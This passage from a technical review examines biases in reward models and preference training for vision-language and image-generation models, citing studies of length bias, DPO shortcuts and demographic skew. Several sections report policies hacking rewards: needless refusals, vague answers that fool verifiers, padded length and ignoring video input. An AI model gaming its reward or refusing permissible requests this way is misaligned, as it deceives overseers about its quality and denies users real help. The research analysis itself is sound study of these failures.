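GPT-4o, the judge, tends to favour fuller answers, while reward models trained on POVID learned to penalise description that the question didn't ask for. Part of the LLaVA-Bench drop could therefore come from this mismatch rather than a loss of quality. Conversely, some of VLFeedback's gains may reflect preferences that GPT-4o shares with GPT-4V, the earlier OpenAI model that labelled the dataset.

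Li and colleagues estimated the score for each N below 64 by averaging over every possible set of N answers from the 64. The answer that the reward model scores highest appears in N/64 of those sets, so its weight in the average grows from 6% at N = 4 to 50% at N = 32 and 100% at N = 64. The estimate therefore moves steadily towards that answer's score as N grows. Li and colleagues report that the shortcut-aware models gained more from a larger N and were more robust to over-optimisation.

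### A length bonus that the judges share

Zang and colleagues applied a length filter to their reward model's training pairs. This made the PPO-trained policy's answers shorter but also lowered its scores.

| Policy | Average tokens on WildVision | WildVision | MIA | MM-MT | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| PPO, with length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
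| PPO, without length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

Zang and colleagues kept the filter even though scores were higher without it. They attributed the higher scores to the judges' bias towards longer responses, which the benchmarks' evaluation prompts don't penalise.

If the benchmark's judge shares the reward model's bias towards longer answers, the score reflects length as well as quality, and a policy that exploits the bias scores higher. The unfiltered policy wrote 87 more tokens per answer on WildVision and scored 1.6 points higher. A judge that added 0.02 points per extra token would account for the whole gain, and a slightly larger bonus would hide a loss of quality.

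A test without a judge could expose the problem. Zang and colleagues ran several such tests, including multiple-choice questions and short answers that a program can match, but only on the filtered policy. On most of them, it scored about the same as the starting model, for example 79.0 against 79.4 on MMBench and 63.4 against 63.7 on MathVista. The large gains were in open-ended chat, which the PPO prompts emphasised and which only a judge can grade. It is therefore hard to say how much of the jump from 37.5 to 74.6 on WildVision reflects better answers.

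This appears to be the closest that published work comes to training policies by reinforcement learning on biased and repaired versions of the same preference data. It changes one cue, in one model, and has no human ratings of the two policies. (A later section covers best-of-4 and DPO results for the cleaned data in *DT2IT-MRM*.)

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised an essay in response to an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human ratings of the same essays fell, even though the model's weights never changed.

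### Learned rewards can still help

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a worse policy. The small policy that Zhang and colleagues trained in *BaseReward* improved on other benchmarks as well as WildVision. After one pass over the data with only the learned reward, its score rose from 54.7 to 56.3 on MMStar, a general test, from 43.1 to 45.4 on a hallucination test, and from 36.9 to 38.8 on reasoning about real-world images. Its score fell on only one of nine measures, MathVista.

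Several of those tests have fixed answers, so a shared bias towards long answers can't explain all the gains. The training was short, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen after ten times as many steps.

The same experiment included another reward model, R1-Reward, which had scored 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 72.8% for BaseReward. The policy trained with R1-Reward still did worse than the one trained with BaseReward on seven of the nine measures. BaseReward had scored higher on two other reward benchmarks, so which reward model looks better before training depends on the benchmark.

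### Reward hacking with rules and judges

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of reward hacking in vision-language models. Its rewards come from rules and AI judges, not from models trained on preference data. It therefore shows what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward, but not how much of the imperfection a biased dataset would cause.

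The main task is to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them with GRPO on 649 requests and tested them on 320 others. They compared three rewards:

- **Decision only (R1)** checks whether the model refused, but not what it said.
- **Reference keywords (R2)** adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
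- **Image keywords (R3)** also gives points for naming things in the image and deducts points for content words found in neither the image's keyword list nor the reference.

R1 shows how a reward can go wrong. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. A policy that can't tell the two apart does better to refuse when the chance that a request is risky is above one third. In the training set, 36% of requests are risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the question would earn more by refusing everything than by answering everything.

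R1 also deducts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if the answer is longer than five words. A six-word irrelevant answer to a harmless request scores 1.54 points, while a careful 100-word answer scores 0.6.

Yao and colleagues measured reward hacking by having a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, compare each output with a reference answer. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of outputs that this judge classifies as hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies.

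| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only (R1) | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Reference keywords (R2) | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Image keywords (R3) | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Two other metrics compare each trained model with its starting point. The judge scores both answers to the same request from 0 to 10. The Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in score, and the Worse Rate (WR) is the share of requests on which the score fell. With R1, the ROG was −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest, which gave a worse answer on 54.9% of requests. With R2, the ROG was positive at every size, between +0.01 and +0.48, but even the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse answer on 26.4% of requests.

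In this experiment, reward hacking decreased with model size under all three rewards, whereas Wang and colleagues expect in their survey that it will grow as models become more capable. But the rewards were simple and the training was short, so larger models had little chance to find more sophisticated exploits.

### Did training create the failures?

A trained model may hack because it already did so before reinforcement learning. To separate the two cases, Yao and colleagues introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate:

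$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained model's answer and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ is the answer of the fine-tuned model that training started from. NRFR exceeded RHR for the smallest and largest models under both R1 and R2. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created failures.

The metric alone doesn't establish that. It shows that hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen, but not whether the starting model's answers were hacking too. If the starting model needlessly refuses in 30 words and the trained model refuses in 10, the reward rises slightly and the case counts towards the metric. The negative ROG under R1 is better evidence because it compares the quality of the two answers directly.

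When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous requests to the data, RHR under R1 worsened from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model. They attribute this to the reward's design rather than the difficulty of the requests, because R1 always gives a higher reward for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. But RHR also rose under R2, from 25.5% to 30.6%, even though R2 gives a higher reward for answering, so difficulty probably plays some part.

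### Checking the image with an unreliable verifier

RHR was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with R3 than with R2 at all four model sizes, even though R3 takes the image into account. A policy can earn R3's bonus by naming objects from the image without using them to answer the question. With 320 test requests, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

Yao and colleagues then tried a better verifier on chart questions, using Qwen3-VL-235B to check during training whether the image supported each answer. This lowered RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only when the verifier is reliable.

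That is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. The same model also verified the chart answers and judged the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would look better on the final test. The PPO experiment has the same problem with length.

### Does the algorithm matter?

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues designed a reward to be exploited. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long replies. They compared GRPO with RLOO, which measures each answer's reward against the average of the others in its group, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that clips updates differently.

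Across model sizes, GRPO's RHR ranged from 48% to 53% and RLOO's from 67% to 68%. DAPO's RHR fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable.

The way each algorithm calculates its updates helps to explain the gap. If one of eight answers includes the 5-point sentence and the rest score −1, RLOO gives that answer an advantage of 6, while GRPO's standardised score is about 2.6. GRPO therefore takes a smaller step towards the exploit. But GRPO was also generally slower to reach a high reward, and any algorithm that fully optimised this reward would refuse everything, so the ranking may partly reflect how far each algorithm had got when training stopped. GRPO's standardisation also scales up small biases.

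### One weak reward can spoil a large training run

Developers of larger systems have run into the same problem. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two open vision-language models, describes a training run on many kinds of task at once. The developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for some other image questions.

On one group of single-image questions, the reward rose without any gain in accuracy. On multi-image questions, the policy learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited flaws in the verifier. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on science benchmarks such as MathVista dropped sharply, although the science verifier was sound. All the tasks update the same weights, so a bad reward for one can damage performance on the others.

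The report also gives examples from pilot runs of more than 500 steps. Asked to count objects, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it gave "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Neither reply is false, and some AI verifiers accepted them. The developers responded by using a separate, unit-tested verifier for each kind of task. Their final recipe also left out the KL penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point, so the reliability of the reward matters more.

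A verifier can pass an accuracy test and still fail in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a fine-tuned verifier for mathematics that had scored well on a fixed test set. At each checkpoint, the researchers drew 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o independently grade the policy's answers. The training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged, and training eventually collapsed. The fixed test set contained none of the answers that the policy later learned to write.

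In *VeriGate* (2026), a learned reward for individual reasoning steps similarly rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat. The test used only hard problems, on which every method scored close to zero, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it seems.

### Ignoring the video while getting the answer right

A reward for correct answers doesn't guarantee that the policy uses the image or video to find them. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions about videos. The reward was weighted 90% for the correct answer and 10% for the right format. Xu regularly shuffled the frames of test videos and recorded how often the model's answer stayed the same.

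For about the first 16 steps, 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. The share then jumped to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different random seed produced almost exactly the same pattern.

Xu interprets the jump as a sign that the model stopped using the video. But shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model could also give the same answer because one frame was enough. A test with blank frames would better separate the two explanations.

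Xu also tried subtracting a penalty, $\lambda$, whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after the shuffle. With $\lambda = 2$, the share of unchanged answers settled at 48%, but accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu suggests that the lost accuracy had come mostly from shortcuts. The penalty itself could also explain the drop. Even at $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that stays the same earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the policy earns more by answering incorrectly when a single frame is enough to settle the question.

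The penalty's effect depended heavily on when it began. Starting from checkpoints of the unpenalised run, Xu applied the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ for 50 steps. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the jump, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began afterwards. In a longer run with the penalty on from the start, the policy developed the behaviour and later lost much of it, so the behaviour is reversible, but 50 steps were not enough to undo it once it was established.

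## How direct preference optimisation can teach a model to ignore the image

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, but a bias in the preference pairs still reaches the policy, because DPO has a reward built into it. The experiments below test this on open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

### The reward inside DPO

The derivation of DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. With the image $m$ and the question $q$ written separately, the reward is

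$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

In DPO, the implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's. The optimal policy's normalising constant, $Z$, cancels in the loss because both answers in a pair have the same image and question. DPO fits the implicit reward with the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model, so it can also lower the loss by learning cues from length, style or authorship. Learning such a cue directly changes the policy's answers.

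The log ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|q)} + \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y|q)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|q)}\right]$$

The first part is the change in the answer's probability when the model gets no image. The bracket is the change in how much the image adds to that probability. DPO's loss depends only on their sum. If training makes the chosen clock answer 20 times more probable and the rejected one 20 times less probable, with or without the photograph, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are +0.3 and −0.3. The loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.44, even though the bracket is still zero and the model has learned nothing about reading the clock.

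### Training without the images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether DPO needs the images in its training data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, the early version of VLFeedback, and trained a second copy on the same pairs with the images removed. They then tested both models, with images, on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6. The model trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly higher.

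Wang and colleagues call the problem unconditional preference, meaning the model learns to prefer some answers whatever the image shows. The result resembles that for text-only reward models, which lose little accuracy on their own dataset.

Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, however, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. The experiment also shows only that the images added almost nothing to training, not that the trained model ignored them in the test. The model did often accept a false description of the image contained in the question, which suggests that it sometimes ignored the image. But it averaged 1.50 on such questions, up from 0.83 before DPO, so DPO did not create this weakness.

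### Comparing images as well as answers

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first keeps the chosen answer fixed and changes the image:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|m',q)}\right)$$

Here $m'$ is a less informative image, by default a random crop of less than 20% of the original. If the implicit reward depends only on wording, it is the same for both images and this loss stays at 0.693, so the model can reduce the loss only by responding to the image.

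The second term is an anchor:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|m,q)} - \delta\right)$$

DPO's loss falls as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, so training can make both answers less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. Wang and colleagues saw this happen often. With $\delta = 0$, the anchor term pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above zero, so that the answer becomes more probable than it was before training. The full loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO, image and anchor terms.

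| Model | Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

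Experts rated Bunny's answers with mDPO as good as or better than its answers with DPO on 89% of the questions. About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from only about a dozen questions with a false premise, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Bunny may also have hallucinated fewer objects partly because it said less. On another benchmark, AMBER, the share of visible objects it mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4%.

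The two new terms work best together. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's MMHalBench score by 0.08, and adding only the image comparison raised it by 0.22. Adding both raised it by 0.68.

Later reruns of mDPO gave mixed results. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with mDPO on the same 21,400 examples. mDPO was more accurate on AMBER's questions with fixed answers (80.6% against 71.3%), but did worse on Object HalBench, where 19.9% of its descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 12.9% for DPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the same model on RLHF-V, and mDPO scored lower than DPO on MMHalBench (2.99 against 3.29). They kept mDPO's original settings,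 which may not suit the new data.

### Measuring the gain that needs no image

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked both sides of the split above during training. They measured how much the log-probability of an answer rose with the image, and how much it rose without it:

$$R = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|q)}$$

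They call $B$ the language bias. The difference $R - B$ is the bracketed term in the earlier equation. When they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V with DPO and an anchor term, $B$ rose faster than $R$ for the chosen answers. The image therefore added less to those answers' probability than before training.

This measure can exaggerate the problem. Suppose "11:20" has a probability of 50% with the photograph and 1% without it. Training can at most double the probability with the photograph, but could multiply the probability without it by 100. An answer about a particular image starts out improbable without that image, so $B$ has more room to rise.

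Training before DPO also contributes to the bias. While LLaVA was learning to imitate good answers in that earlier stage, $R$ and $B$ rose almost together. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model, $R$ had a clearer lead over $B$ during preference training, so the bias was weaker but still present.

To counter the bias, Chen and Li add a penalty computed without the image:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|q)}{\pi_\theta(y|q)}\right)$$

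The penalty falls as the answer's probability without the image drops relative to its probability in the starting model. It can apply to chosen or rejected answers and needs no new data. Chen and Li add it to DPO with an anchor, so the fair comparison is with the middle row of this table.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on RLHF-V | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object |
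|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.11 | 66% | 11.0% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.42 | 54% | 15.8% |
| DPO, anchor and penalty | 2.91 | 43% | 12.3% |

The gain depends heavily on the dataset. With 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, the scores in the same order were 2.68, 2.77 and 2.82, so the penalty added only 0.05 points.

Plain DPO did best on Object HalBench. Chen and Li attribute this to the metric, which a model can score well on by repeatedly describing a few obvious objects. Such a model would normally mention fewer of the visible objects, but on AMBER the DPO model mentioned 52.7% of them and the penalised model 53.2%.

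Three people also checked descriptions of 100 photographs for six kinds of error. Compared with the model before preference training, the DPO-trained model invented fewer objects but made more errors of nearly every other kind, such as wrong attributes, numbers and relations. A model could produce this pattern by learning which objects it tends to invent and no longer naming them, which doesn't require it to use the image more. Adding the penalty made several kinds of error less common.

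### Rejected answers written with part of the input missing

Developers can make rejected answers that show the fault they want to remove, instead of changing the loss. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) added noise to a model's image features and used the resulting answers as the rejected ones. As they added more noise to the features of a bear picture, the word "bear" became less probable, until words such as "person" and "man" were more probable. Pi and colleagues attribute this change to the model's much longer training on text.

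Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, extended the idea to both the image and the question. They kept the pairs in RLAIF-V and used LLaVA-1.5-7B to generate two more rejected answers for each pair, one with the image masked, to bring out guesses based on the question, and one with the question masked, to bring out irrelevant description. They named the enlarged dataset RLAIF-V-Bias.

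Some of these answers turn out to be good. Asked the colour of a bear it can't see, a model will probably say brown, which is wrong for a polar bear and right for a brown one. To limit the damage from such pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the DPO loss on the new answers with

$$L_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - p^k}{k}, \qquad 0 < k \leq 1$$

where $p$ is $\sigma$ of the gap between the two implicit rewards. As $k$ approaches 0, this becomes $-\log p$, the usual cross-entropy loss of DPO. At $k = 1$, it is $1 - p$, the absolute error.

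In the gradient, DPO weights each pair by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the labelled winner. The new loss weights it by $p^k(1-p)$. With $k = 1$, the new loss lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. It therefore mainly discounts pairs whose labelled winner has a low probability under the model. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that pairs with a good "rejected" answer tended to have smaller gaps. They therefore set $k$ during training to $1 - \sigma(\alpha \psi)$, where $\psi$ is the average gap in a batch and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, so that smaller gaps give a larger $k$ and a stronger discount.

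This works against random labelling errors but could preserve a shortcut. When a correct label contradicts a text cue that the model has learned, $p$ is also low, so the loss gives less weight to a pair that could correct the model. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping ordinary DPO for the original pairs.

They tested the method on VLind-Bench, which measures reliance on common knowledge and on language habits. Higher scores mean less bias.

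| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Common knowledge | Language habits | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on RLAIF-V | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| DPO on RLAIF-V-Bias | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0% |
| Full method on RLAIF-V-Bias | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7% |
| Full method, same amount of data as RLAIF-V | 51.3 | 40.9 | 28.3% |

Most of the gain on VLind-Bench came from how the model trained on the new answers rather than from the answers themselves. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the full method beat DPO by only 5.0 and 3.9 points.

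mDPO scored just 0.3 and 0.4 in the same comparison. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored exactly 0 on both measures, so something cruder than poor vision may be at work, such as giving the same reply to every question.

Masking the inputs also reintroduces a length cue. In the hand-checked sample, chosen answers and those written without the image differed by more than 60 tokens on average. For answers written without the question, the average difference was about 199 tokens, with the truly biased answers and the good ones differing in opposite directions. A policy could lower its loss on many of these pairs by changing the length of its answers.

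### Can a damaged image become the new shortcut?

In mDPO's image comparison, the intact image is always preferred. A policy can therefore lower the loss by making any answer less probable when the image looks cropped, whether or not the answer is true.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with two images and two answers. For each image they find a similar one in the dataset and write a correct answer to the same question for both. The policy then learns to prefer the first answer with the first image and the second answer with the second image. If it relies only on wording and favours the first answer by $t$, its total loss is

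$$-\log \sigma(t) - \log \sigma(-t)$$

This is lowest at $t = 0$, where it equals $2 \times 0.693$, no better than chance on each pair. Penalising damaged images doesn't help either, because both responses in each comparison are paired with the same image.

| What the loss compares | Can a wording cue alone lower it? | Can spotting a damaged image alone lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to one image (DPO) | Yes | No |
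| One answer with two images (mDPO's image term) | No | Yes |
| Two answers with two images, each answer correct for one | No | No |

The policy could still learn a shortcut from a combination of cues. If the second image is always synthetic and its answer always has a distinct style, the policy can match that style to synthetic images.

The symmetric version also fixes a mathematical flaw in mDPO. When the two sides of a comparison have different images, $Z(m,q)$ and $Z(m',q)$ no longer cancel, but mDPO drops the leftover term, $\beta \log\big(Z(m,q)/Z(m',q)\big)$. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.89 on MMHalBench when trained with Liu and colleagues' method, against 2.71 with mDPO and 2.44 with DPO on the same training data. On AMBER's fixed-answer questions, the method was only 2.0 points more accurate than mDPO.

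Results with different contrast images give some evidence that the model learns shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crops with random, unrelated images, Bunny still scored 2.81 on MMHalBench, close to the 2.96 it scored with crops. But 40.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions mentioned an absent object, about the same as the 40.3% without any image comparison. Telling unrelated pictures apart is easy, and apparently did not teach the model to name objects more accurately.

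Li and colleagues use three contrasting photographs per pair instead of one. If $a_i$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward with contrasting image $i$ minus its implicit reward with the true image, their image loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{a_i}\Big)$$

Images that the policy still confuses with the true one have a large $a_i$ and contribute most of the gradient. The researchers look for useful images by comparing candidates in the feature space of CLIP, a model that represents images and text together. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few active features, to help pick images that differ from the true one in varied ways. They then correct for the uneven selection with importance sampling, which divides each image's weight in the gradient by its probability of being drawn.

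The table gives the average improvement over the starting model across five benchmarks, with RLHF-V as the training data.

| Model | DPO | DPO with three random images | DPO with three selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.1% | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.1% | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9% | −0.4% | 5.4% |

Random images helped LLaVA little and made both Qwen models worse than plain DPO did. The selected images improved all three models, but the strongest gained only 1.5 points over DPO.

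Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that fully synthetic contrast images differ from photographs in style and background, so a model can reject them without checking the detail that matters. They instead used an image editor to change one detail of the original photograph, producing 19,453 examples. The edited images were closer to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 against 72.9 for synthetic images.

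The edited pairs were harder for the policy to fit, as one would expect if they offered fewer shortcuts. They also gave better results for all six training methods on both 7-billion-parameter models, though by only 0.08 to 1.23 points on the overall score. Deng and colleagues also changed the answers, making each contrasting answer a minimal rewrite of the original, so the gains can't be attributed to the images alone.

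Deng and colleagues also found that swapping the image instead of the answer scored 1.97 points lower than plain DPO with synthetic images and 0.56 points lower with edited ones. Fewer style cues could explain the smaller drop with edited images, as could the $Z$ terms, which should be closer to each other when the images are nearly the same. Their own method avoids the $Z$ problem by showing the model both images in one prompt and telling it which to answer about.

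These results fit an image-quality shortcut, but none of them isolates it. One could test for it by showing a trained policy a crop that still contains everything the answer mentions. If the answer became much less probable anyway, the policy would be reacting to the crop and not to missing evidence.

### Biased data or an objective that does not need the image

Wang and colleagues argue that poor data may not be the only reason DPO disappoints on vision-language models, since removing the images from the pairs made little difference to the result. But the same would happen if most of the labels could be predicted from the wording of the pairs. mDPO scores higher, but its image comparisons are in effect new pairs, so the gain could come from either the data or the loss. Chen and Li's penalty tests the objective more cleanly because it adds no examples. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's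 MMHalBench score by 0.49 on RLHF-V, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 on VLFeedback, so changing the objective can help, but how much depends on the data.

The evidence that biased data teaches models to ignore the image is stronger than the no-image experiment suggests. Liu and colleagues' symmetric loss is ordinary DPO applied to balanced pairs, in which each answer is chosen once and rejected once. Without the images, DPO can't predict the preferred answers in such data better than chance. On VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, by contrast, text-only reward models predict 85% to 99.5% of the labels. DPO allows a model to ignore the image, and the wording of most public pairs makes that an easy way to lower the loss.

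Balancing the pairs does not fully solve the problem, though. When Liu and colleagues removed only the symmetric term from their method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.7%, while its MMHalBench score fell from 2.89 to 2.53.

Adding more data of the same kind has given conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that extra pairs did not improve DPO for Bunny. In Chen and Li's experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO's MMHalBench score rose from 2.25 with 1,000 VLFeedback pairs to 2.68 with 10,000 and 2.80 with 30,000. The DPO objective therefore doesn't impose a fixed limit on performance, but we can't tell from these scores whether the model was making better use of the images.

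Preference labels can also favour text over the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs in which the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one followed misleading evidence in an image. After training, the model followed misleading images less often overall. But when the image came before the text, the model already favoured text, and training widened that gap from 68.9 to 88.1 points. When the text came first, the model favoured the image, and training narrowed that gap only from 68.5 to 65.6 points.

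Repeating the no-image experiment on balanced pairs would help to separate the two explanations. If DPO with images then clearly outperformed DPO without them, the wording of the original pairs would be the main cause. If the two still scored the same, the objective or the starting model would account for more of the problem.

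## Demographic preferences in reward models for image and video generation

The preference pairs described so far contain two written answers about one image. Reward models for image generation instead learn from one prompt and two images, and the policy they train produces images or video. Because both images share the prompt, its wording can't predict the label, so any misleading cue must be in the images. Findings about these models therefore don't carry over directly to models that write text.

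The case still matters because researchers have traced one kind of bias in who appears in pictures from the preference data through the reward models to the trained policies. No one seems to have done the same for the image-and-text preference data used to train models that answer in text. The nearest studies test either text-only reward models, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does, or finished vision-language models, as *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) does.

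### Two datasets of image preferences

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where visitors typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or called a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image and asked again. The version used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these examples to make a reward model called PickScore. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, except on ties.

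HPDv2, the second Human Preference Dataset, contains image rankings by hired annotators. Its developers took prompts from real users and had a language model rewrite them, partly to remove bias, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The annotators then ranked images from ten generators by quality and fit with the prompt, giving priority to quality. The developers fine-tuned CLIP on these rankings to make HPSv2.0. A later version, HPSv2.1, uses unreleased data.

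### What people chose

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language models to find image pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman, then sorted the pairs by activity, such as baking or riding. Annotators preferred men in 18 of the 26 activities with usable pairs in HPDv2, while users preferred women in 11 of 18 activities in Pick-a-Pic.

These counts are weak evidence on their own. If each activity were equally likely to favour men or women, at least 18 of 26 would favour men about 4% of the time, and at least 11 of 18 would favour women about 24% of the time. The counts also leave out how large each preference was. Cai and colleagues give no separate figures for prompts that ask for a man or a woman, where picking the matching image is correct.

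For ethnicity, they report that White people account for 43.3% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40.1% in Pick-a-Pic, and call this a strong preference. But the figures don't account for how often each group appears in the images. If White people also made up 43% of those in the rejected images, annotators would have shown no preference, and if White people made up 60%, annotators would have favoured other groups. A reward model learns from the difference between chosen and rejected images, so these shares alone aren't enough to determine what it would learn.

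### Scoring matched images

Cai and colleagues tested the reward models on pictures made by FLUX, an image generator. They covered 42 activities and seven ethnic groups, with 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnic group and gender. FLUX might be prompted for "an East Asian woman" baking cookies, for example, but the reward model scored the picture against a prompt that said only "an East Asian person". The researchers standardised the scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's.

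HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than pictures of women. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher, by 0.10 and 0.12 standard deviations. CLIP, the starting point for all three, scored women 0.07 higher on the same pictures, and neither HPSv2.1 nor PickScore differed significantly from it on average. The link from dataset to reward model is therefore clear only for HPDv2 and HPSv2.0.

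The strong preference for White people in HPDv2 should have led HPSv2.0 to score pictures of White people highly, but the model scored them lowest of the seven ethnic groups. When Cai and colleagues converted the scores into shares, White people got 10.1% and Middle Eastern people 17.4%. Equal treatment would give each group 14.3%.

### Video models before and after training

The third stage is the policy. Cai and colleagues generated videos of people doing the same 42 activities, and three vision-language models labelled the gender and ethnicity of the main person. The gender score is

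$$G = \frac{N_{\text{men}} - N_{\text{women}}}{N_{\text{men}} + N_{\text{women}}}$$

A score of 0 means equal numbers, and 0.5 means three men for every woman.

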